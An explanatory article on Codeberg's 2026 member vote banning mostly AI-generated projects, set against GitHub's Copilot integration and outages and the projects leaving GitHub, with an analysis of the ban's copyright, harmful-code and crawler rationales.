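# Codeberg's ban on mostly AI-generated projects and the search for an alternative to GitHub

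## What are GitHub, Codeberg and a code forge?

Codeberg is a German non-profit that hosts free and open-source software, meaning software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144 to ban projects consisting mostly of AI-written code. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, Codeberg's announcement of the result, disappointed many developers who had seen the site as the natural place to go when leaving GitHub, the far larger host that Microsoft owns. About ten days later, the software developer Lalit Maganti replied to them in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* (2026). Maganti wrote that Codeberg had never offered itself as neutral infrastructure, and that the disappointment exposed a gap no other site had filled either. Judging that claim requires knowing what GitHub does for a project besides storing its code.

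### From a bug report to a merged fix

Suppose a small program for renaming photographs crashes whenever a folder has an accent in its name. A user can report the crash on the project's page on a code forge, a website that hosts code and provides tools for working on it together. The user opens an issue, a numbered discussion thread about one problem, and describes what happened. This requires an account on that forge. The account works for every project on the site and collects the user's contributions and notifications in one place, but it can't be used on a different forge.

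A volunteer reads the issue and decides to fix it using Git, the version-control program that all the forges discussed here use. Git keeps a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the files with an author, a date, a short message and the identifier of the commit before it. Git computes each identifier from the commit's contents, so nobody can alter an old commit unnoticed, because its identifier and those of all later commits would change. The volunteer runs `git clone` to download the current files and the project's entire history, and can then work offline. They start a branch (a side line of commits that leaves the main line unchanged), correct the three lines that mishandle accents, and save the fix as a new commit.

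So far the fix exists only on the volunteer's laptop. Only a project's maintainers can write to its repository, which holds its files and history. The volunteer therefore pushes, or uploads, the branch to a personal copy of the repository on the forge and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can review and merge. The forge displays the old and new lines together, and a maintainer can comment on any of them. Meanwhile, the forge's continuous integration (CI) server fetches the proposed version, builds the program and runs the project's tests, perhaps once each on Linux, Windows and macOS. If the Windows run fails, the volunteer pushes a second commit and CI runs again. Once the tests pass, a maintainer merges the pull request. Git then joins the branch to the main line, and the forge closes the issue and notifies the person who reported it.

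That person still has the broken program. The maintainer marks the merged commit with a version number and publishes a release, which is a page on the forge with ready-to-run files and a list of changes. The user then downloads the fixed program from that page.

Before any of this, the user and the volunteer had to find the project. Forges help with this through search, profile pages and stars, which are public bookmarks that show others what a developer finds interesting. Pull requests and issues also help people discover projects and each other. In *Before GitHub* (2026), the veteran open-source developer Armin Ronacher recalls professional relationships and friendships that began because an issue or a comment thread "made two people aware of each other", and describes GitHub as part of the social infrastructure of open source.

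Git itself handles cloning, branching, committing and merging. Developers can do the rest without a forge. Linux kernel developers do much of it by email, though Maganti points out that most GitHub users don't know how to work that way.

The distinction between Git and the forge also determines how hard it is to move a project. Every clone is a full copy of the code and its history, and Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the command that sends such a copy to a second host, `git push --mirror`. The forge stores issues, review comments, accounts and stars in its own database, outside Git. An importer can copy the text of old issues to a new forge, but it cannot give the people who wrote them accounts there or change people's habit of looking for the project at its old address. CI instructions usually move with the repository, but developers write them for one forge's system and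 may have to rewrite them for the next. Maganti quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who announced in April 2026 that the terminal program Ghostty would leave GitHub, as saying that "the issue isn't Git, it's the infrastructure we rely on around it".

### GitHub

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it would buy GitHub for $7.5 billion and completed the purchase that October, according to the news archive of the software directory AlternativeTo. Since January 2019, GitHub has given every user unlimited free private repositories, which only invited people can see. Microsoft is now closely involved in GitHub. When GitHub presented its new products in October 2026, Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, described them on GitHub's blog, according to Constantin (2026) in *GitHub Universe*.

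According to rOpenSci's *Code Hosting Options Beyond GitHub* (2025), a guide for scientists who write software in R, GitHub is "by far the most widely used" code-hosting platform, and its popularity and free basic service have made it central to open source. By its own count, GitHub had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, with 230 new repositories every minute, according to heise online's *GitHub*, a German news report from October 2025.

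GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) is the company's latest yearly report on activity on its site. In the twelve months to 30 September 2026, developers and their agents pushed to GitHub 17.9 billion times, and those pushes carried many of the year's 34.3 billion commits, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Maintainers merged 1.3 billion pull requests over the year, or about 3.5 million a day. These totals generally include private repositories, so they overstate open-source activity. GitHub had 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier, and needed an extra 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage to cope, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

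### Codeberg and the people who run it

Codeberg's founders set up their association in September 2018, between the announcement of Microsoft's purchase of GitHub and its completion, and opened the website in January 2019. The association, Codeberg e.V. (*eingetragener Verein*, a registered association under German law), is based in Berlin and funded by donations and membership fees. In its documentation, Codeberg describes its mission as building and maintaining "a free collaboration platform for creating, archiving, and preserving code", and objects that the hosting of volunteers' work is dominated by commercial platforms, whose plans outsiders can neither see nor control.

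Anyone can use the site without joining the association, but only active members can vote on its rules. According to Codeberg's sign-up page, active membership is for people who contribute to free software and starts at €24 a year. Supporting members pay the same minimum but cannot vote. Companies pay at least €100 and cannot vote either, even if they depend on Codeberg.

The voting members meet at an annual assembly, where they decide on the budget and discuss proposals, which they then vote on online. The ballot on AI-written code ran for 14 days, and OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) gives its closing date as 22 July 2026. Every second year the assembly elects up to eight people to the Presidium, which meets a few times a month, carries out the proposals that members have accepted, answers the press and organises the volunteers. The Presidium appoints an Executive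 Board of at most three people, who are responsible and legally liable for daily operations. All three board members for 2025–2026 also sit on the Presidium. A change as large as the ban went to the whole voting membership, and the Presidium's job was to put the result into effect.

Codeberg had 1,208 members in late 2025, according to a newsletter that is undated but looks back on a privacy policy that took effect on 2 October. Of these, 786 had votes, 415 were supporting members (61 of them companies), and 7 were honorary members. The site had more than 300,000 repositories and had recently passed 200,000 accounts. Codeberg has grown quickly since 2019, when an early newsletter reported 38 active members and 1,038 repositories.

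In the July vote, 516 members cast a ballot, including 14 who abstained. Codeberg put turnout at around 50% of active members, which implies roughly 1,030 eligible voters, nearly a third more than the 786 in late 2025. That is still a tiny fraction of the people who use the site. The 786 voters amounted to about one for every 250 of its 200,000 accounts. Whether this counts against the vote is a matter of opinion, since the fee is low and contributors can join, but most users never have.

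Codeberg is tiny next to GitHub. By the two hosts' own figures from late 2025, GitHub had about 900 times as many accounts and 2,100 times as many repositories. It was adding 230 repositories a minute, enough to match Codeberg's entire collection in under a day. These counts include abandoned accounts and empty experiments, so they are a poor guide to how much serious work happens on either host. They do suggest that someone who comes across a project is far more likely to already have an account on GitHub than on Codeberg.

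### Forgejo, the software underneath

The Codeberg service runs on Forgejo, free software that anyone can install on their own server to get a forge with accounts, issues and pull requests. Forgejo began in November 2022 as an offshoot of an older program, Gitea, and has since become a hard fork, which is a copy developed independently of the original. Codeberg e.V. backs Forgejo's development and owns its internet domains. In *Governance*, an early Forgejo document, the project's members accept that this ultimately puts them under the association's control, but they expect to make their own rules in a way compatible with Codeberg's.

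People often confuse Codeberg with Forgejo, and the difference matters for the ban. Codeberg's terms of use apply to people who use codeberg.org, not to a university, company or hobbyist running Forgejo elsewhere. Codeberg itself points users to other public Forgejo sites and says that moving between them is easy.

### What Codeberg already turned away

Codeberg already restricted what people could host before the ban. Public work on the site has to carry a free licence, and until late 2025 the terms of use recognised only licences approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, two bodies that vet such licences. Read literally, this rule excluded blogs under Creative Commons licences, although Codeberg hosted them anyway. The members' assembly then agreed on its own definition, which allows books, slides and artwork for games. Codeberg said the change also made it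 more independent of outside organisations.

Codeberg restricts private repositories. Someone who contributes to free software may keep up to about 100 MB of private material, and a free project may work in private when necessary, for example while preparing a security fix. Codeberg says that people who contribute to no free software are in the wrong place. Projects should ask first if they want more than 750 MiB of Git storage, 1.5 GiB of packages and attachments, or large amounts of CI. Codeberg does not accept payment for exceptions because it does not want to become a "general-purpose code forge" like the commercial ones. GitHub lets a company keep its whole codebase private without contributing to free software.

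In practice the administrators have been more lenient than their rules. They judge private storage case by case and tolerate some old projects with awkward licences. Still, Codeberg differed from GitHub in more than size and ownership well before July 2026, because its rules already limited the terms on which people share their work and the resources they use. The rule added that month concerns how the code was created.

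### Code that nobody typed

Three terms recur in the dispute. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that writes text and code. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex both run on LLMs. A coding agent is a program that uses an LLM to write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. In vibe coding, a person tells an LLM what software they want and writes or reads little or none of the code.

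In the story of the crashing photo program, an agent could do all of the volunteer's work. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes how a developer gives an instruction in plain language, the agent drafts the commits, and the draft arrives as an ordinary pull request for a human to accept, adjust or reject. Using an agent this way is vibe coding if the maintainer merges the draft unread, but hardly so if they read it line by line and send half of it back. The finished repository may look the same in both cases.

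AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, or 110 million that month. Rojas reports the share as a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. The share measures proposed changes rather than lines of code, and it doesn't show how many projects are mostly written by agents.

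## Why are projects looking for an alternative to GitHub?

Developers who want to leave GitHub usually either object to AI, which GitHub has built into much of the site, or find the site slow and unreliable. The second group would want to leave whatever was causing the problems. People often conflate the two complaints, partly because many announcements mention both. But developers who object to AI want a host that keeps it out, while those tired of outages want a reliable host, and they may use AI every day.

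### Copilot and the move into CoreAI

GitHub's main AI product is Copilot, a coding assistant that it previewed in 2021 as an extension for Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. Copilot began by completing code as people typed. By August 2025 it could also review code and build whole applications, and had more than 20 million users, according to a post on GitHub's blog by Thomas Dohmke, then its chief executive.

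Dohmke announced that he was leaving and that GitHub would carry on "as part of Microsoft's CoreAI organization". He would stay until the end of 2025 to help with the transition. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025) cites an Axios report that Microsoft did not plan to appoint a successor and would give the main leadership duties to people in CoreAI. CoreAI, which critics call Microsoft's AI division, also maintains many of the company's developer tools, but its name did nothing to reassure people who already thought GitHub cared too much about Copilot.

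GitHub then announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (25 March 2026) that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from people using Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data include prompts, Copilot's output, code snippets, file names and the structure of repositories, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. People who had already opted out kept that setting, and the change did not apply to customers on the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside companies that provide AI models.

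The new terms apply only to what passes through Copilot, which is much less than GitHub stores. Each Copilot user has to opt out individually, so a maintainer cannot opt out on behalf of a project's contributors. Moving the project to another host would not solve this, because a contributor can clone the repository from Codeberg, open it in an editor with Copilot installed, and send the same snippets to GitHub.

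### Projects that left over AI

Kord Extensions, a toolkit for writing bots for the chat service Discord, is the clearest case of a project leaving because of AI. Its maintainers wrote in *Moving to Codeberg*, an undated announcement from late 2025, that GitHub had trained Copilot on open-source projects without permission, and that an early version of Copilot had copied a well-known function from the video game *Quake* and attached the wrong licence. They also objected to AI's environmental damage, its exploitation of labour and its use as an excuse to fire people. They disliked the prompt box on GitHub's homepage, its AI-generated code reviews, and its tools for generating issues and pull requests, which projects could not turn off, but they did not mention outages.

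The maintainers had banned AI-generated contributions since 2023. In June 2025, two months before Dohmke's announcement, they asked their community whether to move and where, and members voted overwhelmingly for Codeberg. The project was therefore already discussing a move when the reorganisation settled the question. By the time the maintainers announced the move, they had transferred two template projects and set up their own machine to run CI jobs. They planned to move the other projects over the following months.

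Gentoo, a Linux distribution, also had a policy against AI before it began to leave GitHub, having banned AI-created contributions in April 2024 (LWN, *Gentoo bans AI-created contributions*, 2024). In January 2026, Gentoo's developers announced plans to move to Codeberg in their review of 2025, "mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories", according to Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub*.

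Gentoo had less to move than most projects because it runs its own servers for its main Git repositories and bug tracker, and intends to keep them. It used GitHub to host mirrors, which are synchronized copies of the originals, and to give outsiders a familiar place to submit pull requests. In February 2026 Gentoo opened its first mirror on Codeberg, which heise online's *Too much Copilot* describes as a first step in leaving GitHub. According to the project's announcement, reposted as *Gentoo Linux begins Codeberg migration to phase out GitHub repos*, contributors could now use either site, and other repositories would follow gradually.

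### Zig and the trouble with Actions

In the same farewell message, Dohmke called Actions, GitHub's CI service, "the world's leading CI solution" and said it was used for 3 billion minutes a month. Three months later, the Zig programming language project left GitHub, largely because of Actions.

In *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg*, published by the Zig Software Foundation on 26 November 2025, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley explained why the project was leaving GitHub. According to Kelley, GitHub Actions had begun choosing which jobs to run "seemingly at random", and the maintainers could not intervene manually. Jobs piled up until even commits on Zig's main branch went untested. The foundation changed hosts rather than spend donations on more CI machines to work around the problem.

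Kelley also complained that Microsoft's staff had neglected Actions because the company cared more about AI, and that GitHub had pushed people to "file an issue with Copilot". Kelley thought this push partly explained why contributors kept breaking Zig's strict ban on AI, but described fewer violations as "a bonus" of leaving. Zig therefore belongs mainly with the projects that left over reliability, even though its rules on AI are as strict as those of Kord Extensions.

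The foundation made its GitHub repository read-only that day, even though GitHub Sponsors, the site's donation service, brought in a large part of its income. It asked donors to switch to the non-profit Every.org.

Complaints about neglect also concern GitHub's code review pages. In *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, Maganti describes notifications as unreliable and large pull requests as painfully slow to navigate. GitHub had only just added stacked pull requests, which split a big change into a series of smaller ones that people can review separately. Large software companies have used them for well over a decade, and Maganti found GitHub's version buggy. Maganti objects more to GitHub's priorities than to AI itself, because an agent that writes more code is little help to maintainers who struggle to load the page where they review it.

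### The outages of 2026

GitHub's availability report for April 2026 lists ten incidents that degraded its services, compared with two in January, six in February and four in March. According to GitHub, every code search failed for more than two hours on 1 April, and the incident took 8 hours and 43 minutes to resolve fully.

The two incidents that GitHub called "not acceptable" came later in the month. On 23 April, a fault in the merge queue undid work that maintainers had already accepted. The merge queue combines approved pull requests in order, so that busy projects don't have to merge each one by hand. When a group contained several pull requests and the project used "squash" merging, which turns each pull request into a single commit, later merges could remove the changes made by earlier ones. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. Git still held all the commits,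 but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically.

On 27 April, GitHub's search system became overloaded and stopped returning results. Parts of the issue, pull request and project pages rely on search, so they appeared empty, although no data had been lost. People could still push and pull code with Git, but GitHub acknowledged the disruption was significant.

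Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), an outside count, uses GitHub's public status page to record every incident, however small.

| Month in 2026 | Incidents | Hours with an open incident | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 27 | 135 | 19% |
| May | 22 | 34 | 5% |
| June | 24 | 54 | 8% |
| July | 27 | 43 | 6% |
| August | 27 | 75 | 10% |
| September | 14 | 46 | 6% |
| October | 25 | 54 | 7% |

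Over the seven months, GitHub had at least one open incident for about one hour in twelve, though it was down for far less of the time. In October, for example, Pingoru's list included 41 minutes when two of the AI models available through Copilot worked poorly, which most people with a repository on GitHub would never have noticed. GitHub's monthly reports use a stricter standard and give much lower totals. Its availability report for August 2026 covers five incidents, two of which affected only Copilot. The company counted two incidents in September and eight in October. Among the months that both counts cover, April was the worst in each, but neither count shows a steady recovery afterwards.

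Some of the August failures were severe. On 6 August, a routine update to Actions briefly took some servers out of service, and the others could not handle the extra traffic. A bug then sent cancelled jobs to the machines that run CI, which kept retrying them while valid jobs waited. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak and overwhelmed one data centre, disrupting logins, issues, pull requests and Actions for much of the working day in Europe and America. At one point the outage-tracking site Downdetector had nearly 3,000 reports, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*.

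### Ghostty and other projects tired of outages

Hashimoto created Ghostty, a program in which developers type commands, and had visited GitHub almost every day since joining in February 2008 as user number 1,299. In *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, Hashimoto (2026) described keeping a journal for a month and marking each day on which an outage got in the way of work, which was almost every day. On the day Hashimoto wrote the post, a failure in GitHub Actions had prevented any review of pull requests for about two hours.

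The post appeared on 28 April, a day after the search outage, but Hashimoto had written it more than a week earlier and had been planning the move for months. The Ghostty project was talking to several possible hosts, both commercial and free-software, and would keep a read-only mirror on GitHub. Hashimoto's personal projects would stay where they were for now. Hashimoto would "love to come back one day" if GitHub made real improvements instead of promises.

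Six months later, Ghostty still appeared to be working on GitHub. Ghostty's *1.4.0* (2026), the notes for its release of 27 October 2026, links to GitHub for source code, pull requests and security advisories. Hashimoto had warned that the project would need time to remove its dependencies on GitHub, and the release notes give an example of one. Ghostty's maintainers had asked for CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws, and were still waiting for GitHub to assign them weeks later. The project also has to continue development while it moves, with 172 contributors and 2,889 commits in seven months.

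Smaller projects can move faster. On 14 September 2026, Anita Graser announced in *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg* (Graser, 2026) plans to move the data-analysis library MovingPandas and other remaining projects in the following weeks. Graser had tested Codeberg for over a year, had already moved the related project Trajectools, and was happy with Codeberg. Graser had also noticed "the further decline of Github performance". The announcement came nearly two months after Codeberg's vote on AI, so the ban has not deterred everyone who is leaving GitHub over reliability.

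Other projects have considered leaving GitHub but stayed. In July 2026, a member of the Open Robotics forum, where developers discuss free software for robots, complained in the thread *GitHub & Code Hosting* that GitHub sometimes failed to load the pages needed to read code. Someone replying on behalf of the organisation described contingency plans for a sudden departure, which the recent outages had brought back to mind. They preferred Codeberg because it is a non-profit, and ruled out running a forge except as a last resort because the organisation lacked the resources. The organisation had no firm criteria for when to leave, and a move would be "a huge undertaking". GitHub may have to get much worse before a large project finds moving worth the effort.

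### How GitHub has answered

GitHub has repeatedly apologised for the outages. Its fullest explanation came in April 2026 from Vladimir Fedorov, its chief technology officer. GitHub had begun a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. Fedorov said the main reason was coding agents, whose use had "accelerated sharply" from the second half of December. A single pull request can involve Git storage, permission checks, Actions, search, notifications and several databases. When agents open many more pull requests, the load rises across the whole site, and one slow component can delay the others.

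This explains why GitHub needs more capacity, but not the two incidents Fedorov apologised for. The merge queue failed because of a software fault, and Fedorov attributed the search failure to a probable attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. GitHub had not yet isolated the search system from the rest of the site because it had prioritised other work.

The surge also cannot explain complaints from before it began. Zig left GitHub in November 2025. A month earlier, GitHub Actions had a failure that lasted nearly three and a half hours. According to the monitoring company IncidentHub, 29% of jobs on GitHub's larger machines failed during that time, though only 1.4% of all runs did. Agents were already in use by then, but GitHub says the sharp increase started later.

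The August outages fit the explanation better. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, Fedorov described both of that month's main incidents as capacity failures. Monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. (GitHub's later figure for September, 7.38 billion, is much higher and may count something different.) Fedorov wrote that the growth "does not excuse these outages", because GitHub had failed to expand critical components in time and its working practices had not kept up. GitHub thus attributes much of the pressure to agents but blames itself for being unprepared. That seems right for August, but maintainers who use no AI still have to wait behind other people's agents.

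In April, GitHub promised to put availability first, then capacity, then new features. It also promised to separate critical services so that one failure would spread less, to report small incidents as well as large ones on its status page, and eventually to run on more than one company's cloud. By Fedorov's August post, GitHub had added a lot of hardware, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was handling about 58% of its load, up from 12% in May. After the August failures, GitHub limited how often its services retry failed requests, because retries had made the 17 August outage harder to end.

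This work appears to have helped. Between April and August, commits doubled while the hours with an open incident fell from 135 to 75. But the move to Azure brings its own risks. On 27 October, GitHub was moving database tables between data centres when a scheduled clean-up deleted about 59 million records from one of them. The copying fell behind, and for about an hour some automated tools received errors indicating that repositories did not exist. In the August report, GitHub described a recent fix to Actions as a temporary measure that provided about three months of spare capacity.

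All of these promises concern reliability. GitHub lets Copilot users opt out of AI training, but it has no plans to reduce AI's role on the site. In his farewell message, Dohmke looked forward to a billion developers working with billions of agents, which is nearly the opposite of what Kord Extensions or Gentoo wanted to hear.

### Why the reason for leaving matters

Fixing one of the two complaints would not bring back a project that left over the other. If GitHub worked perfectly for a year, Hashimoto would have the results that the Ghostty post asked for. Kord Extensions would still have no reason to return, because its maintainers objected to Copilot and never complained about reliability. If GitHub removed Copilot but Actions kept failing, Kord Extensions would have a reason to return and Ghostty would not.

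The difference also affects where each project can move. Kord Extensions, Gentoo and Zig all restricted AI before Codeberg did, so Codeberg's ban on mostly AI-generated projects is little obstacle to them and may attract them. The ban is more of a concern for Ghostty, whose founder, Hashimoto, uses AI to build it. His website lists the essays *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*, from October 2025, and *My AI Adoption Journey*, from February 2026. One vibe-coded feature doesn't make Ghostty a mostly AI-generated project, and it might well be within Codeberg's rules, but Hashimoto would have to consider how a host's limits might apply as his use of AI grows.

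Armin Ronacher, who wrote *Before GitHub*, is in a similar position. In *Codeberg Divides*, published two days after the vote closed, Ronacher (2026) disliked plenty about GitHub and wanted it to face competition. But Ronacher could not reliably say how much of the code in many of their own recent projects was written by AI, and wanted a host that is predictable, dependable and "reasonably neutral" towards legal open-source software. Moving to Codeberg may spare such developers GitHub's outages, but they would have to show that a person wrote enough of their code.

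## What did Codeberg ban, and for what reasons?

Codeberg keeps its terms of use (ToU) in a Git repository on its own site, so members propose new rules through pull requests, as they would code changes. The ban on mostly AI-generated projects began as pull request 1253. Its title was "ToU extension to prohibit LLM-extrusions", according to a post in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum. "Extrusions" is a rude word for what LLMs produce.

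### From the assembly to the result

The proposal went to Codeberg's annual assembly, where each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. A member who attended complained afterwards that the text was already final, so people could ask for clarification but not for changes. The member wanted to know whether AI-generated projects really burdened Codeberg's servers, but worded the question badly and got an answer about crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect text and code from websites.

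Something similar happened with a cryptocurrency proposal that members voted on at the same time. When a user suggested clearer wording on its pull request, the person who had opened it replied that the text could not change because it had gone out for votes. The Presidium or the Executive Board could make small clarifications later, according to the copy of the discussion in traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*. It is normal to fix the text before a ballot so that everyone votes on the same words, but this meant that anyone who wanted a different rule on AI, such as an exception for code that a person had reviewed, had to ask for it on the pull request beforehand.

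The 14-day online vote closed on 22 July 2026, with 358 members in favour, 144 against and 14 abstaining. Codeberg announced the result the next day.

The ban won 71% of the yes and no votes. OSnews' *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* wrongly reported this as "over 70% of Codeberg members". Only about half of the roughly 1,030 eligible members voted, so about 35% of eligible members voted for the ban and 14% against it. The views of those who didn't vote are unknown, but opponents would have needed another 215 votes to win, which is more than 40% of the non-voters.

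Many users who are not members heard about the ban only after the vote, and some went to the pull request to ask questions. According to the member who had attended the assembly, Codeberg closed that discussion and sent people to a chat room. The Presidium also locked the cryptocurrency discussion, blaming an apparent influx of people from other sites. It added that members unhappy with that change could propose reversing it at the next assembly. Members could presumably do the same for the AI ban, though they would have to wait a year.

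### The votes on AI training and cryptocurrency

In a separate vote, members promised that Codeberg would never use its users' code or data to train LLMs or other generative AI. Posch (2026), in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*, described this as a motion to forbid scraping, and argued that it is consistent for a host that forbids scraping for LLMs to also refuse code that LLMs write. But the promise covers only Codeberg and its own services. It does not stop an AI company from downloading public code, which Codeberg still invites everyone to copy with `git clone`.

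Codeberg's terms still allow a project to contain plenty of AI-written code, but the wording that accompanies the promise is much broader than the ban. The association believes that LLMs and similar tools are "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software", which, taken literally, would mean refusing all AI-written code.

The cryptocurrency proposal, pull request 1254, also passed. It prohibits content that harms Codeberg's reputation, "such as cryptocurrency related projects". SourceHut, another code forge, had already banned such projects in 2022. Its founder, DeVault (2022), wrote that people mostly used the technology for get-rich-quick schemes and crime, and that hosting these projects exposed new victims to scams and damaged SourceHut's reputation.

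Codeberg's users immediately disagreed about what the new wording meant. One asked whether it covered general cryptography libraries, which cryptocurrencies also use. Another, who was building a voting app with its own currency, had chosen Codeberg for its ethics and did not want to leave. A third argued that the rule applied only to projects that actually harmed Codeberg's reputation, for instance by scamming people, and that cryptocurrency was just an example. The Presidium referred readers to that comment when it locked the discussion. If moderators follow this reading, an honest cryptocurrency project can stay. The ban on AI-generated projects applies even to projects that harm nobody.

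At least one project left Codeberg because of the two bans. Sudhanshu K (2026) reported in August, in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*, that the makers of the Helium web browser had removed their mirrors from the site.

### What the AI clause prohibits

The new clause bans users from sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, and names Claude and OpenAI Codex as examples. The stated reasons are that such projects have an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. For both reasons, the clause refers to existing terms, including the requirement that public work carry a free licence.

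The clause applies to whole projects, so a maintainer may still ask an LLM to explain an error, write some tests or draft a function, as long as people wrote most of the project's code. Borisov points out in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that there is no exception for generated code that a person has reviewed. A mostly generated project is banned even if its owner understands and maintains the code.

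Suppose one developer writes 60% of a program by hand and has an agent generate the other 40%, which the developer never reads. A second developer has an agent write 80% of a program, then reads every line, tests the program, and rejects whatever looks wrong. The clause permits the first program and bans the second, though the second developer probably knows their code much better.

Codeberg has also described the ban more narrowly than the clause does. The ballot email called it a proposal to disallow vibe-coded projects, and Codeberg used the same term when it announced the result. That term hardly fits the second developer, who reads every line. Members could follow a link to the exact text before voting, but nobody knows how many noticed the difference.

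### Copyright

Two separate copyright problems can arise with generated code. Perhaps nobody owns it, or perhaps it copies something that somebody else owns.

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that purely AI-generated material is not copyrightable. A work may be copyrightable if a person has creatively selected, arranged or modified the generated material, which the Office decides case by case. Prompts alone are generally not enough, according to the *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance*, last revised in August 2026 by the Apache Software Foundation, a large American non-profit that publishes open-source software. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that only natural persons can be authors under American copyright law.

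This matters to a site that hosts free software because free licences depend on copyright. A licence gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, people don't need permission to use it. That makes little difference to a licence that already lets them do almost anything, but a copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms, and nobody can enforce that condition without copyright. A company could put the code in a closed product without sharing its changes.

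Codeberg is therefore right that the status of such projects is unclear. The Apache Software Foundation also calls the question "currently unsettled" and warns that the answer may differ between countries, which is a concern for a German host with users worldwide. The foundation still accepts generated code. Its *Policy recommendations* state that a lack of copyright does not by itself rule out a contribution, though later users of the code should bear it in mind.

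Apache is more concerned about the risk of copying. Contributors must check that the AI tool's terms let them release its output under the Apache licence. They should also make reasonably certain that the output contains no third-party material, or that they have permission to use any that it does contain. Some tools flag output that resembles their training data, and contributors can also scan for known open-source code. The foundation admits that these checks aren't always enough, because many tools don't flag similar output and scanners detect only code that is already in their records. It recommends naming the AI tool in the commit message so people can find the generated code later.

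It is unclear how serious the risk is. The Apache Software Foundation's unofficial draft *AI-generated code in Apache projects* says the chance that generated code is legally a derivative of someone else's work is "currently small". But copying does happen, as with the *Quake* function that Kord Extensions complained about.

Codeberg's announcement also makes a related accusation of "license laundering". An LLM trained on copyleft code can generate very similar code without the licence, and a developer can then publish it while ignoring the original conditions. Whether this breaks the law depends on how closely the new code resembles the old. Codeberg's complaint is partly moral, since the original developers shared their work on the understanding that others would do the same.

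All these concerns support some rule about how people produce code, but they are a poor fit for a rule about projects that are *mostly* generated. A single copied function is a problem whether the rest of the program is 5% or 95% AI-written, so a concern about laundering should also apply to the smaller amounts of generated code that Codeberg still allows. The share matters for ownership, because a person who wrote most of a program clearly owns most of it. But the US Copyright Office also gives weight to creative arrangement and modification, which the clause ignores. Substantially rewriting generated code could create copyright, while merely reading and approving it would not.

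The right to publish AI-generated code can depend on the developer's subscription. The Apache Software Foundation's *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use (Draft)* warns that a tool's free plan may limit people to personal or non-commercial use even when its paid plan does not. Two developers could therefore generate the same program with the same tool and have different rights to publish it, and counting the AI-written lines would not reveal the difference.

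### Harmful code

The other reason given in the clause is that mostly AI-generated projects have few safeguards against harmful code. This fear is reasonable if nobody has read the code, because an agent might install a dangerous package or leave a security hole, and the owner of a vibe-coded program might not know.

People also write harmful code, and Codeberg's terms already addressed it before the vote. Unread code is risky because nobody has checked it, so the obvious remedy is to require a review. Codeberg could have asked the owners of generated projects to review their code, or to label it so that users know what they are downloading. Instead, the clause excludes these projects even if their owners review the code carefully, and it lets a mostly handwritten project include thousands of unread lines.

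One practical argument for Codeberg's approach is that moderators can't see whether a project's owner has read its code, and anybody can claim to have done so. If most generated projects have had little review, authorship is a rough but usable guide to which projects deserve suspicion. But moderators can't reliably tell who wrote the code either, as Borisov notes, so the advantage is small.

### Crawlers, drives and empty projects

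Most of the announcement concerns reasons that do not appear in the clause at all. Several of them are about money and servers.

Codeberg complains that AI companies' crawlers put its site under heavy load. The crawlers try to open every page instead of cloning a project with Git. They request every possible filtered view of an issue list, and every file as it stood at every point in the project's history, even if the file never changed. Each request can trigger a database query that takes a lot of computing power. Administrators spend time on defences instead of improving the site, and the defences sometimes limit or block legitimate users too.

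That is a good reason to block crawlers, but it doesn't justify a rule about authorship or a limit on how many resources projects may use. Crawlers also visit handwritten code, so if every mostly generated project left Codeberg, they would have fewer pages to read but would still visit the rest. SourceHut had the same trouble in 2025 and dealt with it more directly. DeVault (2025) explained in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut had installed Anubis, a program that keeps out aggressive crawlers, and pointed to the limits on automated collection in SourceHut's terms.

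The price of hardware is a better argument for limiting how much storage projects use. A type of drive that Codeberg bought for €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock, which Codeberg blames on demand from AI. Codeberg owns its machines, so it pays the higher price only when it replaces or adds drives.

But a gigabyte of storage costs the same whether a person or an LLM filled it. Refusing AI-generated projects also won't make drives cheaper, since Codeberg's users are a tiny part of the demand that pushed prices up. Codeberg could respond by tightening its quotas or asking large projects to justify their storage, which it already did before the ban.

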